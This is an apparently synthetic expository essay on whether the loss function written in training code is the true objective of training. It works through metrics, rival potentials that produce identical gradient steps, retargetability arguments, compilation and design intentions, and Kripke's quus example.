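# Is the loss function written in the training code the true objective of training?

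## What a training step does, and why its path does not fix one objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs it on examples, scores the outputs, changes every weight a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. The score comes from a loss function, which rates the outputs with one number, where lower is better. Researchers commonly describe training as minimising this loss, and they call the loss the training objective, meaning what training aims at.

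The same sequence of weight changes counts as descent on many different functions, and some of those functions rank weights differently. This ambiguity starts in the arithmetic of a single training step. The weight changes alone therefore do not determine whether the loss in the training code is the true objective of training. The text of the program or the purposes of the people who wrote it might determine this, or perhaps nothing does.

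### One training step

Suppose a network has two weights. It multiplies its input by the first, w₁, and multiplies the result by the second, w₂. The input and the right answer are both 2, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. The network computes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and then 3 × 1 = 3, which is too high by 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.5.

The program then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This step, the backward pass, applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. Near the current output, the loss rises by 1 per unit of output. The output rises by 1 per unit of w₂, since w₂ multiplies a 1, so the derivative for w₂ is 1. Each unit of w₁ adds 2 to the middle number, and each unit of the middle number adds 3 to the output, so the derivative for w₁ is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, (6, 1).

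The optimizer turns the gradient into a change of weights. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number (the step size, or learning rate) and subtracts the result from the weights. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are 0.44 and 2.99. The output is now about 2.63 and the loss about 0.20. The next step starts from these new weights.

A large language model has billions of weights. It outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The program computes this loss on a random batch of examples at each step, which is why the plain method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, a widely used and more elaborate optimizer, keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the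 weight by roughly −η m/√v, where η is the step size (*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent*, 2025). This scales down the steps of weights whose gradients have been large.

The coded loss is the scalar that the program computes and differentiates. The update rule is the complete map from the current weights, the data and the optimizer's stored averages to the next weights. In all the cases above, the coded loss enters the update rule only through its gradient, so adding 100 to the loss everywhere leaves every update the same.

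### Why "steepest" needs a metric

Textbooks describe gradient descent as walking downhill by the steepest route. The steepest direction is the one that gives the greatest drop for a step of fixed length, so it depends on how length is measured. Physical ground comes with its own distances, but a space of weights does not. The loss function does not determine whether a change of 0.01 in w₁ is as long as a change of 0.01 in w₂.

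Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, describe a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, this method gives a different route up the same mountain. Even with a single variable, the path depends on how that variable is expressed. Let the cost be (x − 1)² and start at x = 2. Descent in x gives x(t) = 1 + e^(−2ηt), while descent in √x gives x(t) = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8ηt)). At ηt = 0.25, the first path is at about x = 1.61 and the second at about x = 1.07, although both minimise the same cost by following the instruction "subtract the derivative".

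What removes the ambiguity is a metric: a rule for measuring the size of a change in the weights. In the standard case it is a table of numbers, a matrix M, which may vary from place to place. The squared length of a change a is aᵀMa, and M has to be symmetric and positive definite, which means that every change other than no change at all has a positive length. The update in the steepest direction is then

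Δθ = −η M⁻¹∇L

where θ stands for all the weights together and ∇L for the list of partial derivatives of L. The product M⁻¹∇L is the Riemannian gradient. When M is the identity matrix, length is ordinary length and the formula reduces to plain gradient descent. When M makes a direction expensive, the step goes less far that way. Readers who know Newton's method should not confuse M with the curvature of the loss. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) keeps them apart: the metric is a penalty on moving the parameters, while curvature is a property of the landscape they move through.

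Engineers choose a metric when they choose an optimizer. *MuonBP* (2025) derives different optimizers from different ways of measuring the length of a change to the weights. Ordinary length gives gradient descent, while measuring a change by its largest single component gives a method that moves every weight by the same amount. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and measures a change by the most it can stretch any input, as *MuonIO* (2026) explains. According to *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent*, Adam is steepest descent under both a rescaled largest-component rule and a rescaled version of ordinary length, and in both cases the rule changes from step to step. Replacing SGD with Adam changes the metric but not the loss, and *MuonBP* notes that one motive for choosing a metric is how well it trains in practice.

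Surace and colleagues argue that a theory on which the brain's synapses descend some cost function predicts very little about their route unless it also specifies a metric. For n quantities, an unconstrained metric is a choice of ½n(n + 1) functions, which is about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a network with a billion weights. Their argument is about the many paths that one cost function allows, while the question about training objectives concerns the many cost functions that could produce one path.

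### Two objectives with the same steps

Let a network have two weights, x and y, and consider the loss

L = ½(4x² + y²)

with the ordinary metric. Its partial derivatives are 4x and y. From the point (1, 1), with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × (4, 1) and arrives at (0.6, 0.9).

Now take a different function,

L′ = ½(x² + y²)

with the metric diag(1/4, 1), under which a change in x has half its ordinary length. The partial derivatives of L′ are x and y. The inverse of the metric multiplies the first by 4, so the Riemannian gradient at (1, 1) is again (4, 1) and the step again ends at (0.6, 0.9). The agreement is not special to that point. At every point both recipes subtract 0.1 × (4x, y), so they agree on every step of every run from every start.

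Such functions are called potentials, meaning functions of the weights that a given update rule can be described as descending. Some alternatives to L are trivial. For example, twice L with twice the metric also gives the same steps, but it ranks all points in the same order as L, so nobody would call it a different aim. L and L′ rank some points differently. L is 2 at (1, 0) and 1.125 at (0, 1.5), so (1, 0) is the worse point by L. It is the better point by L′, which is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 1.125 at (0, 1.5).

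A version of this example appears in physics. When heat spreads through a rod with its ends held at a fixed temperature, the size uₙ of the n-th wave in the temperature profile decays at a rate proportional to n². Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* shows that this process is descent on ½Σn²uₙ² under the ordinary metric, and also descent on ½Σuₙ² under a metric that weights the n-th wave by 1/n². If we keep only the first two waves and call the second x and the first y, these two functions are exactly L and L′.

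A learning rule from neuroscience gives a case that nobody built to make the point. Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, study one neuron that receives signals from several others. Let pᵢ be the probability that input i sets off the neuron's next spike. The rule strengthens whichever connection did so, and in the long run one input takes over. Up to noise, and up to terms in the square of the learning rate, the probabilities descend

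−⅓Σpᵢ³ + ¼(Σpᵢ²)²

under the ordinary metric. Dexheimer and colleagues then show that in continuous time the same flow is descent on −½Σpᵢ² under the Fisher metric, which measures a change in a probability relative to its current size. These functions disagree too. Compare the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The first function gives about −0.029 and −0.021, so it favours the former. The second gives −0.22 and about −0.24, and favours the latter. The rule itself refers only to the timing of spikes, so here there is no coded loss to break the tie.

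One might reply that such disagreements are idle. L and L′ both have their lowest point at (0, 0), every run heads there, and it hardly matters how they order the places along the way. But the lowest point can change as well. Consider a single weight that moves in continuous time according to

x′ = x − x³

where x′ is its rate of change. The weight is at rest at −1, 0 and +1. From any positive start it moves to +1, and from any negative start to −1. Under the ordinary metric the potential is ¼x⁴ − ½x², which has a well at −1 and another at +1, both at a height of −0.25. Under the metric eˣ, which makes a change count as longer the further to the right it happens, the derivative of the potential has to be eˣ(x³ − x). With the potential set to 0 at x = 0, it is

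eˣ(x³ − 3x² + 5x − 5) + 5

and its value is about −0.150 at −1 and about −0.437 at +1. The well on the right is now the deeper by far. The metric e⁻ˣ gives the mirror image, with the deeper well on the left.

Suppose a run starts at −0.5 and settles at −1. Under the first potential, training has found a global minimum. Under the second, it is stuck in a local minimum and has missed a much better solution. Under the third, it has found the best solution. The weight follows the same path under all three, and observing more runs would not show which potential is the right one, because the path is also the same from every other starting point.

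### How general the equivalence is

Real learning rules, like the simple formulas in these cases, leave a great deal of room for different objectives. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that almost any rule that reliably lowers some function can be rewritten as steepest descent on that function, and gives the metric needed to do so.

Let g be the direction in which the weights move, and let y be the negative gradient of the proposed potential. In continuous time the potential falls exactly when the product yᵀg is positive, in other words when the angle between g and y is less than a right angle. Whenever that holds, the matrix

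M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

is a metric that works, where the uᵢ are any vectors that span the directions at right angles to g. The check takes one line. Multiply M by g: the first term gives y, and every other term gives zero because uᵢ is perpendicular to g. So Mg = y, which is the same as g = −M⁻¹∇L. Shoji and colleagues also prove that M is positive definite and that every metric that does the job has this form.

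The formula recovers the worked example. At (1, 1) the weights move in the direction g = (−4, −1), and the negative gradient of L′ is y = (−1, −1), so yᵀg = 5. The first term of the formula is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1/5. Every vector perpendicular to g is a multiple of (1, −4), and choosing u = (1, −4)/√20 makes the sum exactly diag(1/4, 1). A different length for u would give a different metric but the same step at that point.

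The formula also covers optimizers that are not defined using a matrix M, such as Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes Muon as taking a layer's gradient, setting all its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) to 1, and stepping in the opposite direction. The inner product of that step with the negative gradient is the sum of the gradient's original singular values, which is positive. So some M exists for Muon's step, at least when the optimizer uses the current gradient and no running average.

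Some of these metrics are more distorted than others. Shoji and colleagues calculate how distorted the metric has to be, measured by the smallest possible ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If ψ is the angle between g and y, this ratio is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|). For L at (1, 1) the angle is zero and the ratio is 1. For L′ at the same point it is about 3.1 (diag(1/4, 1) itself has a ratio of 4). As the angle approaches a right angle, the ratio grows without limit. The more distorted metric still produces the same steps, so if a critic of the rival potentials argued that the function needing the least distorted metric is the real objective, that would be an argument about which description is simpler.

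The mathematics predates its application to learning. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux announced a related result in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, and Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved the continuous-time version in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012). A strict Lyapunov function is one that decreases along every path of a flow, except where the flow is at rest. The 2012 paper shows that, for any such function, there is a metric that makes the flow steepest descent on that function wherever the flow is not at rest.

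### Where the equivalence stops

The main condition is that training must lower the proposed potential. This potential can't be an arbitrary function, because if a step moves uphill on a function, no positive definite metric M can turn that step into descent.

Real training takes finite steps, and a step can overshoot. Shoji and colleagues show that, for a smooth potential, the natural form still holds if the potential falls at each step and the steps are small enough. Their bound on the step size is (1/h) × (‖ȳ‖/‖g‖) × cos ψ̄. Here ȳ replaces the negative gradient and accounts exactly for the drop in the potential over the whole step, ψ̄ is the angle between ȳ and g, and h measures how sharply the potential curves downwards near the step. This bound is unnecessary if the potential curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl.

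The loss in a real run also rises on some steps, so Shoji and colleagues average it over a window of m steps. If the loss is lower after m steps than before them, this average falls from one step to the next, even when the loss itself rises. For random batches, they also use the average update. They tested this by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits with feedback alignment, a method that replaces part of the backward pass with fixed random numbers. Although the loss sometimes rose, its average fell at every step, and they computed a metric that relates the method's updates to ordinary ones.

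The averaged loss at a given moment depends on where the run will go over the next m steps, so it is not the function in the program. A defender of the coded loss who uses this averaging to show that training "really" descends has therefore switched to another potential. Shoji and colleagues leave open the conjecture that every sequence of updates that brings overall improvement can be written as steepest descent on some function.

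Rest points bring a subtler difficulty, which Surace and colleagues treat in their Appendix C. Take the flow x′ = −x, in which the weight decays to zero. The function x² is a potential for it, with the constant metric 2. The function x⁴ also falls along every path and has its minimum at 0. To make it a potential, the metric would have to be its derivative divided by the speed, 4x³/x = 4x². Because x⁴ is so flat near its minimum, this is zero at x = 0, but a metric must give every nonzero change in x a positive length. The function x⁴ is a potential everywhere except at 0, and Surace and colleagues give a general construction that always succeeds once the rest points are left out.

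*Characterisation of Gradient Flows for a Given Functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives the conditions for a function to be a potential for a flow across the whole space, including rest points. The function must decrease along the flow, and the flow must be at rest wherever the function's gradient is zero. At each of those points, the linear approximation to the flow must also be compatible with the function's curvature. Under mild smoothness assumptions, these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The function x⁴ does not meet the assumptions because its curvature is zero at 0. Bárta proves that a flow whose paths spiral into a rest point, as a damped pendulum's do, has no twice-differentiable potential near that point. One such flow is x′ = −y, y′ = 2x − 2y. The function 2x² + y² − εxy decreases along all its paths for small positive ε, and a metric that makes the flow a gradient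 flow of this function exists everywhere except at the origin.

For a training run, this does not restrict the rivals much. The decay x′ = −x with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.9 each time and never reaches 0, so every step of the run is descent on x⁴ under a legitimate metric. The pairs in the examples above, L with L′ and the three double wells, also satisfy the conditions at their rest points, so they are rivals over the whole space.

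### What every candidate has in common

Together, these theorems imply that a flow's paths narrow the candidate objectives to the functions that decrease along all of them, but no further. If a function L is a potential for the flow, its rate of change along the flow is −∇LᵀM⁻¹∇L, which is negative except at rest, so every candidate decreases along every path. Conversely, by the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, any continuously differentiable function that decreases in this way is a candidate wherever the flow is moving.

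If some run passes through point A and later through B, then B is better than A under every candidate potential. Every candidate also has a local minimum wherever nearby runs settle. For x′ = x − x³, they all have wells at −1 and +1, both lower than the hilltop at 0. But the flow does not determine how points that no run connects compare, and those are exactly the comparisons on which the potentials differ. In the example with L and L′, no run goes through both (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), and in the double well, no run leads from one well to the other.

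Surace and colleagues also note that, on a region without holes, a flow has at most one potential for a given metric, apart from an added constant. An argument that singled out the right metric would therefore single out the objective too. For brains, they suggest looking to biology, for instance to the energy a synapse spends on a change. A computer program might seem to offer something better, since people wrote it and named a loss in it. Can facts about the code or its makers determine the objective, given that the path does not?

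One view is that the objective is the scalar that the program computes and differentiates, a component that engineers can replace without changing the rest. Another is that the objective is what the designers built the program to achieve, and that their specifications and choices determine which function that is. The opposing view is that only the update rule has a causal effect in training, and that the loss is just a formal device from which somebody derived the rule.

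## The case that the loss written in the code is the objective

A typical training program contains a line that computes the loss, a call that differentiates it, and a call that hands the gradient to the optimizer. Anyone who reads the program can point to the loss. Nobody can point to a rival potential such as L′ in that way, because it appears only in a theorist's calculation. The implementation argument builds on this contrast:

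1. The program explicitly represents one loss function.
2. The program derives each update from that function, by differentiating it and passing the gradient to the optimizer.
3. Rival potentials, and the metrics they need, are reconstructions that a theorist makes afterwards from the updates.
4. If a program derives its updates from a function it represents, and all the rivals are reconstructions, the represented function is the objective.
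5. So the coded loss is the objective.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first two premises are claims about particular programs, and they hold for the two-weight network with its half squared error. For a program like that, whether the argument is sound depends on the third and fourth premises.

### Differentiating a function and hard-coding its derivative

It isn't obvious why representation should matter as much as the fourth premise says. The usual defence is that talk of objectives becomes meaningless without some such requirement. A dispute about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, illustrates this.

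Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives a construction in which one simplified transformer layer changes its data exactly as a step of gradient descent on a regression loss would. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to guess the partner of 3. A program could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. At w = 0 the derivative is −5, so a step of size 0.1 gives w = 0.5 and a guess of 1.5. The layer instead multiplies each example's x by the new x, weights that example's y by the product, and scales the sum by a stored constant, which gives the same guess: 0.05 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 1.5.

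A LessWrong post about the result, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes a reader who took it as strong evidence that trained networks can themselves be optimizers. The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist objected, distinguishing programs that take a function and compute its derivative from programs that compute one particular function g, which happens to be the derivative of something. The transformers in the paper are the second kind, and nobody could "retarget" them to a different loss. In the example, a step on the mean absolute error would give w = 0.15 and a guess of 0.45. An engineer would have to build another layer to get that answer, because the squared error is nowhere in the existing one to be replaced. nostalgebraist also argued that if an optimizer doesn't have to be able to adapt to a new objective, then any program "optimizes" something, because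 one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

Both sides of the discussion under the post appealed to a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about optimizers that arise inside trained networks. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". One participant thought the transformers met this definition because they perform gradient descent on the squared error. nostalgebraist replied that they fail it, because they don't represent the squared error explicitly.

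It is unclear how far the transformer result carries over to real language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, in *Position: Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They found that the two changed the model's outputs differently, and they regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis. The distinction between the two sorts of program doesn't depend on whether that hypothesis is true.

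An ordinary training program differentiates whatever scalar its author supplies. The differentiation software implements the rules for sums, products and other operations, but has no built-in squared error. The program performs gradient descent *on* a loss, in the sense that the loss and the descent are separate components.

### Changing the loss alone

After its first step, the two-weight network had weights of 0.44 and 2.99 and an output of about 2.63, where the right answer was 2. The gradient of the half squared error there is about (3.77, 0.56). If an engineer edits one line, and nothing else, so that the program computes the absolute error, the gradient becomes (5.98, 0.88), and from then on the program descends the absolute error. This retargetability is the best support for the implementation argument.

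*A new definition of optimizer*, another LessWrong post, uses much the same property to define optimizers in general. A system is an optimizer if one can describe a change to it that in effect changes its objective. One can make this less vague by comparing the length of that description with the length of a description of the new system from scratch. A one-line edit to a training program has a very short description. A chess program full of chess-specific rules is a harder case, because its search procedure might be useful for playing draughts but its list of openings would not be.

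On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one factor causes another if some change to the first, with other relevant factors held fixed, would change the second. Parts of a mechanism are distinct if each can be changed without disturbing the others. By these criteria, the loss and the optimizer are distinct causes of the updates. An engineer can replace the absolute error with the squared error and keep gradient descent, or keep the loss and switch to Adam, and either change generally alters the updates.

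It is worth checking whether a rival pair passes too. Take the program that codes L = ½(4x² + y²) and uses plain gradient descent. Its updates also fit the potential L′ = ½(x² + y²) with the metric diag(1/4, 1). Now suppose the engineer replaces L with

K = ½(x + y − 1)²

and leaves the optimizer alone. Writing s for x + y − 1, the new updates are proportional to (s, s). A theorist who wants to keep the metric diag(1/4, 1) needs a potential whose partial derivatives are s/4 and s. No such function exists. The derivative of s/4 with respect to y is 1/4, the derivative of s with respect to x is 1, and for a smooth function these two numbers have to be equal. So the theorist has to change the metric as well as the potential. What was one change in the program is two changes in the rival description.

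The same thing happens to every other rival metric. If a metric M is to stay fixed while plain gradient descent is retargeted to any smooth loss K, then M∇K must be the gradient of some function for every K. At a point where ∇K is zero, this requires M times the matrix of K's second derivatives to be symmetric, whatever those second derivatives are, so M must be a multiple of the identity matrix there. Losses with a nonzero gradient then require the multiple to be the same everywhere. With two or more weights, the ordinary metric is therefore the only one that works for every K, apart from a constant factor, and its potential is the coded loss.

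This is a better reason to favour the coded loss than its mere appearance in the code. The argument fails for a single weight, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. For example, in the double well x′ = x − x³, a theorist can keep the metric eˣ through any change of loss. Real networks have many weights, so this exception does not apply to them.

Tests based on behaviour alone can't show whether L or L′ is the objective. A reader replying to the 2026 LessWrong post *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* suggested that systems are more like optimizers the more reliably they converge on a target, regardless of starting conditions and obstacles. *The ground of optimization* likewise treats the engine and the thing it optimizes as one system, and uses that system's tendency towards a predictable configuration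 as the test. These are reasonable ways to decide whether training is optimization, but L and L′ share their lowest point, so convergence gives no reason to choose between them. Retargetability uses evidence from runs of *edited* programs, which no run of the original program can supply.

### When the code fixes the metric too

An engineer can choose the metric as deliberately as the loss. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, define steepest descent as choosing the change of weights Δw that minimises

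g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

where g is the gradient, ‖Δw‖ is the size of the change under some norm (a way of measuring length), and λ sets how heavily size counts against a change. The designer picks λ and the norm in advance. With the gradient (6, 1) and λ = 100, ordinary length gives a step of −(0.06, 0.01), exactly the first step of the two-weight network. If the size of a change is its largest component, the step is −(0.07, 0.07).

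Bernstein and Newhouse show that several popular optimizers reduce to steepest descent under some norm when their running averages are turned off. Adam becomes sign descent, which is steepest descent under the norm that measures an update by its largest component. Shampoo, an optimizer for matrices, becomes steepest descent under the spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector and is also the norm behind Muon. Bernstein and Newhouse would like designers to give different norms to layers with different roles, even when the layers have the same shape.

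The implementation argument seems stronger if the program specifies both the loss and the metric, because a theorist then can't change the metric to suit a rival potential. But Muon specifies its norm less directly than its loss. According to slides from the Swedish research centre ELLIIT (2026), Muon's step minimises a linear approximation of the loss over all changes whose spectral norm is at most η.

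Suppose the running average of the gradient is diag(6, 1). Muon sets both singular values to 1, which gives the identity matrix, whose inner product with the average is 7. The average itself, scaled down to the same spectral norm, gives 37/6, or about 6.2, so Muon's direction is better by this standard. But the algorithm applies a formula that somebody derived from the spectral norm and never evaluates the norm itself. Using another norm would mean deriving another formula. In nostalgebraist's terms, Muon's users have a program that differentiates any loss and hard-codes the answer for a single norm. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* adds that the spectral-norm reading doesn't fully fit Muon in practice, since engineers run it alongside a different optimizer.

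This difference between loss and norm is an accident of how people write optimizers. Someone could write an optimizer that accepts any norm and solves the minimisation numerically. Both components would then be replaceable, and we could no longer use retargetability to tell which was the objective. The defender therefore needs a further reason, which is that the loss ranks possible results of training by assigning a number to each network, while a norm applies only to changes in a network.

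Some optimizers build their metric out of the loss, which makes it less clear that the two are separate. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes one by a researcher named Harvey that treats the graph of the loss as a curved surface and measures distances along it. In the simplest version, the metric is I + ∇L∇Lᵀ and the Riemannian gradient is ∇L/(1 + ‖∇L‖²). Adam's metric also depends on the loss, because Adam scales its steps using the squares of past gradients. With either optimizer, replacing the loss changes the metric but not the rule for computing it. The defender should therefore apply Woodward's test to the functions in the program, not to the numbers they produce at a given step.

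A more awkward case arises when we use the same Adam optimizer to train on L and L′ in separate runs. The partial derivatives of L are 4x and y, and those of L′ are x and y. Because Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its derivative, the factor of 4 cancels. Two runs that start from the same weights are therefore identical, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Replacing L with L′ leaves training otherwise unchanged, even though the two losses rank networks differently.

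This can come up in practice. Suppose a program trains two separate networks by adding their losses together, and an engineer multiplies the first loss by four. With plain Adam and no shared weights, this changes the coded loss but not the updates. The loss still causes the updates in Woodward's sense, since many other replacements for it would change them. But the implementation argument implies that the engineer changed the objective, which is hard to square with the idea that an objective guides training.

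### Whether the rivals are reconstructions

The third premise fits the general construction of Shoji and colleagues very well, because their metric contains the update g, which in a training program comes from the coded loss. Someone with only this description and no rule for g couldn't work out the next step.

But an engineer could write down diag(1/4, 1) before any run begins, without having heard of L. Suppose program A implements L and uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, while program B implements L′ and gives x a learning rate of 0.4 and y a learning rate of 0.1. Engineers often give different parts of a network different learning rates, so B is not contrived. At each step, both programs subtract 0.4x from x and 0.1y from y. Because 4 is a power of two, even the rounding in ordinary binary arithmetic is the same.

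L′ is a reconstruction relative to program A, but it is the coded loss in program B, where L is the reconstruction. So the third premise can be true of each program, but it isn't a fact about L′ itself. The implementation argument then implies that A has the objective L and B has the objective L′, even though the two programs produce the same weights at every step from any given start. This is not a contradiction, because A and B are different programs and respond differently to edits to the loss. But the defender must accept that the objective may make no difference to the trained network.

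One might try to avoid this by relaxing the requirement that the program represent its objective. A weaker test requires only that somebody can work out the objective fairly directly by inspecting the mechanism, without simulating the whole run. Code that computes the update directly and never writes a loss fails the stricter test but can pass the weaker one. The weaker test also excludes the most trivial candidates, such as a function that equals 0 at the exact weights where a run ends and 1 everywhere else, because nobody could write that function down without first finding out where the run ends. The loss averaged over the next m steps fails for the same reason.

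But L′ also passes the inspection test. A reader of program A can see that it subtracts a multiple of (4x, y), choose the metric diag(1/4, 1), and integrate (x, y) to get L′, all in a minute and without a simulation. The test therefore rules out objectives invented after the fact, but it leaves A with two objectives that disagree. To get a single answer, the defender has to go back to explicit representation, and then it matters a great deal whether the division of a program into a loss and an optimizer is part of the training process or only of how someone wrote it down.

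### Whether the modules belong to the process

Computer scientists have a similar problem with algorithms. They usually regard an algorithm as more abstract than a program, so two programs can express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise equivalence relation between programs captures this idea. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use either division or repeated subtraction. The subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out, but most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm.

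Blass and colleagues do use one precise relation, behavioural equivalence, which holds between two algorithms that have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. In their example, one program works down a decision tree, looking up seven values, while another looks up all 63 of the tree's yes-or-no values and has a separate clause for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. If the states record only the inputs and the output, the two programs are behaviourally equivalent, and Blass and colleagues count them as the same algorithm. Someone who cares about the extra work would need to describe the programs so that their states include it.

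Whether A and B are behaviourally equivalent also depends on what counts as the state. They are equivalent if the state is just the weights, but not if it includes the value of the loss, because at (1, 0) program A computes 2 and program B computes 0.5. A computer that runs the programs as written holds these numbers in its memory, and an engineer could stop it and read them. To that extent, A and B differ in what the machine does and not just in wording.

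The appropriate description depends on its purpose. Blass and colleagues argue that different purposes give different notions of sameness, and that people who want to extend an algorithm to new contexts care most about the idea behind it. An engineer who plans to change the loss is extending the program in this way and so has good reason to treat A and B as different, whereas someone who will only receive the trained weights has no reason to distinguish them.

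Metric–potential equivalence can't show on its own that the coded loss is unreal, because it preserves the updates but not the loss values in memory or the effects of editing the program. In *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lamport showed that an algorithm with two processes is equivalent to one with N processes, and concluded that processes are insubstantial. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) replied in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* that which equivalence is correct also depends on the beholder, and their reply applies to the coded loss too.

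Still, not every difference between modules is a difference in objective. *Gram Newton-Schulz* presents a replacement for the routine that Muon uses to process its matrices. The new routine works differently inside, but it is mathematically equivalent to the old one and up to twice as fast. Nobody would say that installing it gives training a new objective. The defender can distinguish this from the step from A to B, where the engineer replaces the loss with a different function and then changes the learning rates to compensate.

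The boundary between changing a component and building a new system is also vague. Blass and colleagues describe sorting a pile of exam papers by dividing it into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. With one paper in each stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. Between these extremes, adding one more paper per stack seems like a mere detail. In the comments on the LessWrong post about transformers, its author raised the same difficulty about retargeting. If a transformer could switch between three losses, depending on its prompt or one of its internal parameters, how much of the circuit could somebody change before it was a new circuit instead of a retargeted one? The author thought there might be no clear cutoff. But some cases are clear even when the boundary is vague, and replacing a loss that takes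 up one line of a program is clearly changing a component.

Compilation is a more serious problem for the implementation argument. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions before the computer runs it, and often simplifies it. Blass and colleagues point out that in a program of Euclid's method for a very simple machine that writes the number n as n strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so any difference between the two versions disappears. Something similar could happen to A and B. The updates use only the gradient, so if the program doesn't output the loss, a compiler may leave out the step that computes its value. It may also multiply constants together in advance, which turns A's 0.1 × 4x into B's 0.4 × x. Both programs could then compile to the same machine instructions, with neither 2 nor 0.5 anywhere in memory.

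The defender then has two options, each with a drawback. The first is to say that the compiled program has no objective, because it hard-codes an update just as the transformer layer does. But then an engineer could remove the objective from training by switching on a compiler setting, without changing a single weight. The second is to say that the compiled program inherits its objective from the source code. This may well be right, but it makes the objective depend on where the program came from as well as on what the machine does, so identical instructions running on identical data could have the objective L in one case and L′ in the other.

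## The case that the designers' intentions fix the objective

Once a compiler has reduced programs A and B to the same machine instructions, they differ only in their history. One engineer wrote A in order to lower L, and another wrote B in order to lower L′. A defender of the coded loss can reply that this difference is enough. A kettle is for boiling water because people made it to boil water, and nobody expects to find that purpose in the metal. Training programs might have their objectives in the same way:

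1. A training program can run wrongly.
2. Whether a run is wrong depends on a standard, and the program's actual behaviour does not supply one.
3. For artifacts, the standard comes from how and why people made them.
4. Engineers made the training program to lower this loss.
5. So lowering this loss is the standard for the program, and that standard is its objective.

According to this conclusion, the objective is the standard that a training run can meet or miss. Not everyone will accept this, but it fits how engineers talk, since they say training has failed when the loss stays high.

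The first two premises are easier to judge with an example. Program A starts at (1, 1), where the gradient of L is (4, 1), and its first step should end at (0.6, 0.9). Suppose a memory fault reverses the sign of the gradient's second component. The program then subtracts 0.1 × (4, −1) and arrives at (0.6, 1.1). This is plainly an error, yet L still falls, from 2.5 to about 1.33. The step's direction, (−4, 1), is less than 90° from the negative gradient, (−4, −1). By the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, some metric therefore makes the faulty step steepest descent on L, and another makes it steepest descent on L′, so the step alone doesn't show that it was a mistake.

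A run can also go wrong when every component works. With a step size of 0.55, program A multiplies x by −1.2 and y by 0.45, so its first step goes from (1, 1) to (−1.2, 0.45). L rises from 2.5 to about 2.98, while L′ falls from 1 to about 0.82, though both rise from the next step on. After one step, an engineer who wanted a low L has a reason to stop the run, but one who wanted a low L′ does not yet.

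In the first case the computer did not follow the program, and in the second the program ran as written but did not do what its author wanted. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that an artifact dysfunctions when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do. They argue that whether software malfunctions as other artifacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. The design-history argument needs both levels, because the coded loss is supposed to be a standard for the whole run as well as for each instruction.

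### Why the machine alone does not determine its program

Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument for the second premise. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a 1984 lecture in which Kripke attacked the idea that the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to a computer. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains it using Kripke's "quus" function: x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. A machine that has given correct sums, but only for numbers below 57, has behaved exactly as a quus machine would. If it now answers 5 to "68 + 57", it may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine.

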